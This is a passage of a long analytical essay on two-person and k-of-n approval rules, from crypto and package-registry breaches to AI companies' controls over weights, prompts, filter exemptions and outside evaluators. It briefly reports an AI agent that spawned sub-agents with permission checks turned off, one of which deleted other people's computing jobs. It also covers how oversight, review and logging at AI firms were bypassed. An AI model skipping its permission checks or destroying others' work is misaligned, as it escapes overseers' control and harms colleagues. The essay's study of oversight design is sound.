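Ruby Central was right that the old arrangement was risky. Any owner could change software that runs on a huge number of computers, so a thief needed only one owner's account. That risk was a reason to require two approvals for dangerous changes, which Ruby Central could have proposed without removing anyone. Instead, it put the whole account in one trust domain. The maintainers' objection also matters for security, because people who can lose their access without notice are in a poor position to refuse a bad request from whoever can remove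 them.

The removal was incomplete, because Ruby Central had cut off a maintainer's access to its cloud servers without changing the password of the account that controlled them. Someone changed that password on 19 September, and Ruby Central learned of it only on 30 September, after the maintainer wrote to say he still had access. It said it found no evidence of damage to the service or its data. As at Ronin, an organisation had ended an arrangement but forgotten to revoke the access that went with it.

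On 17 October, Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced a settlement. The team that develops the Ruby language took over the source code of both tools and would manage it with Ruby Central, which kept running RubyGems.org. The announcement did not reinstate the maintainers, some of whom had already opened gem.coop, a rival site offering the same packages. After the settlement, one organisation no longer owned both the code and the website, but the settlement did not establish how a maintainer could contest a future removal.

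### When a higher threshold would have helped

The four cases contain five kinds of failure, since the Ronin theft depended on two of them.

| Kind of failure | Case | Rule on paper | Trust domains needed | Would a higher threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared employer | Ronin's four company validators | 5 of 9 | 1 | Yes, if it exceeded the number of keys within the company's reach |
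| Forgotten delegation | Ronin's fifth validator | 5 of 9 | 1 | Yes, 6 of 9 would have stopped this theft |
| Shared software | Bybit | At least 3 signers | 1 | Hardly, because a fourth signer would have seen the same screen |
| Persuasion of signers | Drift | 2 of 5 | 1 or 2 | Probably, if the attackers had to deceive each signer separately |
| Control by the coordinator | RubyGems | Any 1 owner | 1 | Only if it also applied to removing owners |

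A higher threshold would have been most useful at Drift. If the attackers had a 60% chance of deceiving each council member, independently of the others, their chance of getting at least two signatures out of five would have been 91%, compared with 34% under a 4-of-5 rule. Each further attempt would also have given another member a chance to become suspicious and warn the rest.

A higher threshold would have stopped the Ronin attack, but so would simpler measures. If Axie DAO had withdrawn its permission in December 2021, the attackers would have had only four signatures, too few to withdraw funds. An expiry date would have ended the permission even if everyone forgot about it. Any limit on how many keys one employer controls should also count keys it has permission to use on others' behalf, and the organisation should recheck the limit whenever a key holder changes jobs.

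Raising the threshold gives the least protection against a coordinator. If Ruby Central had needed three owners' approval to publish new code, but could still appoint and remove owners alone, it could have appointed three of its own employees. Similarly, the staff who can open the DNS root key's deposit boxes without the volunteers can bypass the 3-of-7 rule. The Update Framework deals with this problem by requiring outgoing key holders to approve their successors. A group of maintainers could adopt the same rule for its own membership, with an exception for a member whose account has been stolen. But somebody would have to decide when the exception applies, and a coordinator in a hurry would be tempted to invoke it.

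### Visible thefts and invisible successes

Failed attacks become public less often than successful ones, so thefts like these can make thresholds seem less effective than they are. Everyone hears about a theft of $1.5 billion, but an attacker who steals only two of the three keys needed usually goes away, and the owner may never know or may prefer not to say. Ronin reported that Sky Mavis employees were under constant attack from tailored phishing messages. One worked, and nobody has published a count of the others. The 2010 break-in at Tor is one of the few public cases in which attackers reached some key holders but not enough to meet the threshold.

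The thefts would look much the same even if thresholds worked well. In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 rule, each key holder has a 5% risk of capture and a common cause has a 1% risk. Among 10,000 organisations with this rule, about 111 would be captured in a year, 100 of them through a common cause. If each organisation had relied on one administrator instead, with the same common-cause risk, about 595 would have been captured. Someone who read only the incident reports would see mostly shared weaknesses and might wrongly decide that the five keys were useless.

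Those numbers are invented. No published study appears to give a yearly rate of capture for systems with a k-of-n rule, or to compare it with the rate for similar systems under one person's control. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis attributed about 44% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys. Because this is a share of the stolen money, it can't be used to work out how many wallets with several signers had no theft that year.

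Comparing how often wallets with several signers and ordinary wallets are robbed would also mislead. Companies put several signers on the wallets that hold the most money, and those wallets attract the most capable thieves, such as North Korea, which can spend six months on one target. Wallets with several signers could therefore be robbed more often than ordinary ones even if the extra signers made each wallet safer.

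The record is also biased in the other direction, because the capture of an oversight system may go unnoticed. Stolen cryptocurrency leaves a public trail and an empty account, so somebody eventually notices, though at Ronin that took six days. If three of the hospital's key holders were tricked into raising the alarm threshold for one weekend, every signature in the log would be genuine and no money would be missing, so the capture might never be counted.

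Organisations could produce better evidence by reporting partial failures, such as a single stolen key, a signer who spotted a false request or a delegation found still active after it should have ended. They would also need to report how many systems they ran and for how long. Because partial failures are more common than complete ones, useful data would accumulate sooner, and it would show whether the compromise of one key holder makes the compromise of another more likely. The 3-of-5 formula is a reasonable guide if keys are mostly stolen one at a time, but if they are stolen in threes, the organisation has fewer independent key holders than the formula assumes.

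## Two-person rules inside AI companies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions, or *prompt*, of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

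*Dual authorisation*, also called two-person control, requires two authorised people to approve a privileged action. AI companies use it mainly to stop thieves from copying their models. Both approvers usually work for the same company and log in through the same systems, so against some threats they count as one trust domain.

### Three changes to Grok

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar incident in February. Users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and it removed the line after they complained. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk, who controls xAI, was not involved.

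After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat reproduced the promises in full.

CNBC reproduced the strange replies Grok gave in May, and xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt in breach of its policies. The company did not name the person or explain how the change got past review. Some people suspected Musk, who had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but no public evidence shows that he ordered it. When users asked, Grok blamed a "rogue employee", but that isn't evidence either, because a chatbot can produce a plausible culprit without any information about the company's investigation.

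The next failure came within two months. On 6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line. The company later apologised and blamed a code update that was live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

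xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. If it went through the new checks, the reviewers let it pass, and if it didn't, the checks covered too little of the code.

Publishing the prompts helped less than it might have. Anyone could read the new line two days before the worst replies, but few readers could have predicted how it would affect Grok's replies. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the file on GitHub is the one that xAI's servers load. A browser rejects a website certificate that is missing from the public logs, but no similar check prevents Grok from running a prompt that xAI has not published.

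### When every reviewer has the same boss

Review by a colleague is a good defence against an employee who acts alone, and xAI attributed the February change to such an employee. Such review does little to stop the owner, who can pass it by telling two employees to approve what he wants. He can dismiss xAI's reviewers, just as one director can dismiss both the hospital's pharmacist and its head of IT.

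The rule still makes an improper order riskier to give. Suppose each employee who hears of it has a 20% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The order then has a 20% chance of failing or leaking if it needs one employee, 36% if it needs two, and 67% if it needs five. These figures assume that employees decide independently. In practice, colleagues who all fear losing their jobs and own shares in the same company will often decide alike, so a second reviewer probably adds less risk than calculated here.

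A reviewer's ability to resist also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the company can remove reviewers without notice, as Ruby Central removed the RubyGems maintainers, they may sign off first and complain later, if at all.

### Approval for access to model weights

The best-documented two-person rules at AI companies protect a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the company's filters or monitoring.

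In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to end permanent access to the weights and to require several people's authorisation. Anthropic (2026) still lists this plan. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the resulting system. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files and would be more likely to get caught.

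On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated these protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers they had to withstand. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without state involvement. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes everyone who uses the two-person procedure. The procedure may still deter these insiders, but the standard does not require it to stop them. Anthropic presents the procedure's benefit as making the theft of one user's account less dangerous.

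Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard was meant to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, was more likely than theft to make that possible. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. For risks from automated AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves. The point about jailbreaks is fair but limited. The small number of employees with access is a weaker reason, because one employee who posted the weights online could give everybody an unguarded model.

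The exclusion was still in place in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic lists two-person approval among ten controls on the weights, but has blacked out caveats to six of them. It also says no leading AI developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable governments.

In June 2024, OpenAI described a similar system in which employees need approval from more than one person to access storage that contains model weights, and sensitive permissions expire. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which people outside the core research team could not access the weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. In 2025, DeepMind replaced its own security levels with those of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

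Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about the procedure than Google DeepMind has. Google, DeepMind's parent company, has described a broader control on its own servers, which checks that programs and their settings have been reviewed before they run. This kind of check suits prompts and monitor settings better than a rule about weights does, because it blocks unreviewed changes even if an employee is willing to break the policy.

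All these accounts come from the companies themselves and describe their normal procedures. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work, so its employees also had ways around the normal procedures.

### Custodians and split keys

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a stricter design. It comes from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. Security at this level should withstand an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

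The draft takes its definition of dual authorisation from NIST and adds that, for any operation on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a *custodian*, someone with the highest of five security clearances. Custodians undergo the deepest vetting and the closest monitoring. An attacker who has captured two ordinary engineers would therefore still need a custodian. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that contain the protected systems.

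The simpler way for a company to enforce the rule is with an approval program that waits for two people to click a button. The other way is *split knowledge*, in which each person has only part of a key. As with Shamir's secret sharing, an administrator cannot get around split knowledge by editing a setting, but could steal the key if the two people combine their parts on a compromised computer.

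NIST's text includes two cautions, which the draft repeats. Two people who always work together may start to collude, so organisations should consider rotating the duty. They should also consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response.

The draft focuses on the weights and the keys that protect them, and lets each company decide which other commands need two people. A company could therefore follow it closely and still let one engineer change a monitor's settings. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private vetting is good enough, and ask whether governments would have to help, since a company cannot investigate its staff as an intelligence agency can. The current draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned AI, though the task force expects to add some.

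### An exemption that lasted eleven months

Anthropic disclosed a different sort of failure in its risk report of 14 August 2026. Since May 2025 the company had used *classifiers*, filters that check what people ask a model and what it answers, to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from contractors who rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

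The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so no reviewer saw an alert. The hospital equivalent would be an exemption that also deletes its own log entries.

Nobody is known to have captured anything here. Anthropic had an exemption far wider than it realised. It was much more careful with customers who asked for the same freedom, checking by hand whether each organisation was legitimate, how it protected information and whether it had followed the rules before. Outside suppliers vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters were meant to stop.

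After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations.

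That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations was a real attempt, a random sample of 30 had an 8% chance of including it. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

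The error also affected Anthropic's assessment of its own risk. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), written while the filters were still off, did not consider the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

A second signature in May 2025 might not have prevented any of this, since two people can easily approve a setting they both believe is for internal use. An expiry date would have been better. If every exemption lapsed after 30 days, someone would have had to renew this one about ten times, and the renewal form could have shown how many people it covered. Anthropic could also have tested every platform daily with a harmless request that the filters should block. DigiNotar found its false certificates through a routine automatic test, though only after someone repaired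 the test.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticises many of Anthropic's arguments but credits the company for revealing problems it could have kept quiet. Other developers may have similar problems that they have not found or not disclosed.

### Weights, prompts, exemptions and logs

Companies have published much more about how they guard the weights than about how they guard the powers that could disable oversight.

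| What needs protecting | How often staff need to touch it | What one bad action does | Published protection or known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Seldom, with good tools | A theft that nobody can undo | Approval by a second person at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Prompts | Often | Changes every answer at once, but is easy to reverse | Review at xAI, bypassed in May 2025 |
| Monitor settings | Often | Weakens oversight without visible effect | Extra review of some security code at Anthropic |
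| Exemptions | Often | Lasts until somebody notices | Vetting by hand for Anthropic's customers, but not for 50,000 contractors |
| Logs | Seldom | Hides all the other changes | Central logs at Anthropic, but one setting silenced the filters' records |

It makes sense to apply a two-person rule to the weights first. They are a few very large files that most employees can work with through other programs, so a second approval causes little delay. Requiring one for prompt changes would slow work more, because engineers may rewrite a prompt several times a week. It is also less necessary, since a bad prompt is easy to replace.

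But a company can protect its model from theft without doing anything to stop someone from disabling a monitor. Neither the hospital's dishonest administrator nor whoever changed Grok's prompt needed the model's weights. A setting that can turn off the record of its own use deserves at least as much protection as the weights, because the company may have no other way to learn that someone has used it.

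Another incident in the August report shows how exemptions can combine. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The company learned of the agents from the damage. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

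### Rules that bind the chief executive

In the section of its policy on industry-wide safety, Anthropic recommends stricter controls than its own. It says companies should restrict all insiders, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access, once AI can automate most AI research. Anthropic separates such recommendations from what it will do regardless of competitors, and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

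Its own plans include collecting logs of all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. That could expose an executive's misconduct, but only if the executive cannot alter the logs or dismiss the people who read the alerts.

For now, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on each risk report and on any resulting plans to develop or release a model. This resembles a two-person rule, though both people work for the same company. The board and a group of outside trustees must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors' models. At least 200 employees receive each report without redactions, which would make dishonesty harder to hide. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly leaves the final decision on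 releasing a model to its chief executive or a delegate, but lets the board reverse it.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case for rules that bind executives. They argue that even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and that a workforce of obedient AI systems would end that dependence. Without any employee knowing, a chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, some of which might end up running military robots.

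They therefore recommend security that is "robust against senior executives", so that no leader can secretly change a model or use a version without safeguards. Several independent groups should test the models, and AI systems that do research should refuse to help anyone bypass security. By the same argument, a two-person rule works only as long as the second person can say no. If the second approver is an AI system that the executive controls, the executive can approve requests alone.

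Davidson and colleagues accept that there is "a real risk" that a leader strong enough to try to seize power could first abolish many of the safeguards. But they argue that a leader could not remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight or terms of use that a supplier enforces technically. Others would be harder to remove if they caused little inconvenience and most staff understood the reason for them. Some leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity.

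The first reply is the strongest because it relies on people the leader does not employ. The second applies to two-person rules inside a company. If a chief executive has to abolish a well-known rule before abusing his position, abolishing it warns staff and the board. The warning helps only if someone who hears it has the power to intervene.

### Cost, delay and routine approval

Strict security is expensive. When Anthropic activated its 2025 protections, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. SL5 would also require specially built rooms and new hardware, which take years to plan.

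Requiring a second person to approve changes to prompts and settings takes far less work. If a company makes 30 such changes a week and each takes a colleague ten minutes to read, reviewers spend five hours a week on them. Delay is a bigger problem, particularly at night, when an engineer may have to wake someone to get a faulty prompt replaced. A company can avoid most of that delay by letting one person restore the last approved version, as long as that version has no known flaw.

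Approval also becomes a habit. Suppose an approver sees 40 requests a week, and a malicious one arrives once in five years. That is about one in 10,000, and by then the approver has spent years clicking "yes". The best remedy is to send fewer requests. Anthropic's 2024 plan included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, so they would have less reason to ask for it. A request should also show exactly what will change, for how long and for how many people, because an approver learns almost nothing from "Update filter settings".

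### Access in an emergency

Every two-person rule needs a provision for when the second person can't be reached. Engineers often provide a *breakglass* procedure, named after the glass over a fire alarm, which lets one person bypass the normal approval. In a 2020 handbook on secure systems, Google engineers advise restricting the procedure to a few people and places, monitoring every use closely and testing it regularly.

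An emergency procedure is a recovery path, and an attacker will look for it. When the pandemic stopped the DNS root key's volunteers from travelling, the organisations that the volunteers were supposed to keep in check decided that the emergency rules applied. A company's management could likewise invoke its emergency rules whenever the ordinary rule is inconvenient.

The danger depends on what the emergency account can do. Suppose the hospital's monitor crashes at three on a Sunday morning and no drafts get through. The engineer on call needs to restart it and perhaps restore an approved version. She doesn't need to raise the alarm threshold, grant an exemption or delete a log entry, so the emergency account shouldn't allow any of these. If the restart fails, doctors can write orders by hand until more people arrive.

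Using the account should immediately alert all five key holders, including the outside safety body, and the access should end after an hour. The hospital should also count how often staff use the account. Two uses a year could plausibly be real emergencies, but if staff use it twice a week, the normal procedure is too slow and nobody takes the alerts seriously any more.

### Two people for each of the hospital's powers

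The hospital already has a 3-of-5 rule for the alarm threshold. Its other six powers need rules too, and each rule should let one person act alone when the action is both urgent and safe.

| Power | Who must approve | What one person may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the assistant's instructions | An IT engineer and a pharmacist, who both read the exact change | Restore the last approved version |
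| Changing the alarm threshold | Three of the five key holders, with a day's delay for increases | Lower it within set limits, or cancel an increase |
| Granting exemptions | The chief pharmacist and the safety body, for a named drug, ward and period | End an exemption |
| Deleting logs | The privacy officer and the safety body, which keeps a record of the deletion | Nothing |
| Installing updates | An IT engineer and a pharmacist, after the supplier's signature and a test on old cases | Postpone an update for a day |
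| Resetting credentials | For key holders, pharmacists and administrators, someone from IT and someone elsewhere who knows the person | Lock an account, or reset an ordinary user's password |
| Stopping the system | Three key holders, to extend a stop or end it early | Stop the assistant for four hours |

Stopping the monitor should automatically stop the assistant as well. Otherwise an administrator could switch off the oversight and call it a precaution.

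The two-person rule for credentials has to be selective, because a group of six hospitals may reset hundreds of passwords a week, and two people cannot check every reset carefully. The rule should cover the few dozen accounts that can approve changes or stop a draft, since those are the ones an attacker would want.

Under these rules, the dishonest administrator could not have raised the threshold or deleted the log entries alone, and he could not have reset the pharmacist's password to supply a second approval. The director would be harder to stop, because four of the five key holders work for the group, and she could order three of them to raise the threshold without involving the safety body.

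The hospital could adopt the custodian rule from the SL5 draft and require one of the three signatures to come from the safety body. But if the safety body's officer is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance of blocking rises from 0.12% to about 5%. Letting a deputy sign instead would lower it to about 0.3%, if their absences are independent, but an attacker could then target either person.

If the hospital can introduce only two of the new rules at first, it should choose the ones for credentials and updates. Someone who can reset the approvers' passwords can sign as all of them, and someone who can replace the software that counts the signatures can act without any approval.

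## Giving outside bodies a share of authority over AI

Only one of the hospital's five key holders, the officer of the patient-safety body, comes from outside the group. AI companies have also begun to bring in outsiders. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. An outsider's authority depends on what it is allowed to do there and whether the company can revoke that permission.

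### Seeing, publishing, vetoing and stopping

An outsider can *see* if it has access to records, models or staff, and can *publish* if it may tell the public what it found. A *veto* lets it prevent a change by withholding approval, and a power to *stop* lets it halt something already running.

The patient-safety body could hold any of these powers without the others. With its own copy of the log, it would notice that someone had raised the alarm threshold on Friday, but a confidentiality clause might allow it to tell only the director who ordered the change. With a veto, it could have refused to approve the change. If the assistant began suggesting bad doses when nobody had changed a setting, there would be nothing to veto, and the body would need the power to stop the assistant. Vetoes and stops are also of little use to an outsider who cannot see what is happening, because it won't know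 when to use them.

An outside body's independence also depends on who appoints it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. If the director can cancel the safety body's contract, the body's officer may sign against their better judgement, even though the signing key works perfectly.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started on those terms. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026),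 Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Apollo, itself an evaluator, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

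METR had already spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team studied performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

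Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. The amount of important evidence that a right to redact keeps from readers may therefore vary widely between assessments.

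Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the November redactions. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from every other evaluator. Anthropic could let another evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, examine the evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR.

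Fifteen interviews are also few for a company with thousands of employees. If 20 out of 4,000 employees knew about a serious problem, evaluators who interviewed 15 at random would have only a 7% chance of meeting one of the 20. METR can do better by choosing people who work on the subject, but it first has to know which subject to ask about. Letting employees approach the evaluators solves part of that problem.

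### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would do the work.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
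| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the reasoning that the models write before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee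 of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, though the danger from such models is a main reason for putting evaluators inside the company.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

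*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles also include having time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The request is reasonable when a report explains how to get past a monitor. But a company could release the model before the report is published, and the public would then learn of the fault too late to object. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent that. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker 90 days to fix it, then publish even if it hasn't been fixed.

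Critics mostly objected to the limits on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

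The rule about unapproved employees could make assessors less likely to hear about serious problems. Suppose again that 20 people know about a serious problem, and each has a 10% chance of telling an assessor in private. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If the prospect of OpenAI joining the conversation cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one speaks up drops to 18%. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, but it could do so by controlling what assessors publish instead of whom they meet.

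Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI developers choose their evaluators, much as websites choose and pay their certificate authorities, and outsiders would bear much of the harm from a careless assessment. The payment arrangements are less similar. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

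Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR's free access is worth millions of dollars, it has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

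The free access seems the least serious of these complaints, because METR cannot test a model without using it and would not lose its income if a company withdrew that access. But METR would no longer be able to examine the company, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by committing to fixed terms of several years and letting someone outside management decide whether to end them early.

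Other assessors have closer commercial connections. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, which has a partnership to help its clients adopt Claude. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A prospective sale could affect an assessor's judgement as much as owning shares would, but a rule about shares would not cover it.

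An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI model is deceptive.

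Some lawmakers want to license evaluators. SB 813, a California bill that did not pass in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Supporters of licensing argue that a government can set rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and expel evaluators that break them, without employing all the experts itself. The licensing body would then resemble a browser's root programme, which sets rules for certificate authorities and removes those that break them.

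Opponents worry that developers would choose the most lenient licensed evaluator, though a regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself, as in Gujarat. They also worry that protection from lawsuits would remove an existing check. Licensing could also be too strict. If only three organisations qualified, the regulator would find it hard to expel one, just as browser makers struggled to remove the largest certificate authorities. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A licence would be a poor guarantee of expertise or repeatable tests if it fixed this year's methods in law, because the tests are still changing.

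### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

None of the evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. That requires authority inside the company. Anthropic has given some of that authority to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group made up of the outside trustees who must approve some of Anthropic's risk reports.

The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust would elect a growing portion of the board, reaching a majority within four years. Its choices have included Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. A majority of the board could replace the chief executive, though directors owe their duties to the company and need not do what the trustees want. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company selected the first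 trustees, and trustees elect their successors.

In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. Anthropic proposes the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. This veto prevents management from quietly picking a friendly reviewer, provided the trustees know enough about the candidates to object.

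The new power is easier to take away than the shares, because it comes from Anthropic's own safety policy. The company issued four versions of that policy between February and May 2026. Under the 2024 version, the board could approve changes after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

Investors can also change the Trust itself. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most amendments, but its 2023 description included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rises as the Trust's power over the board grows. Anthropic reasoned that the design was experimental and might need correcting, which is sensible. But investors are most likely to want the failsafe when the Trust is costing them money, and that may be when it is working as intended. They would at least need to organise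 many votes, so they could hardly use it in secret. Selling shares to new investors also changes who could assemble the majority.

### OpenAI's board and foundation

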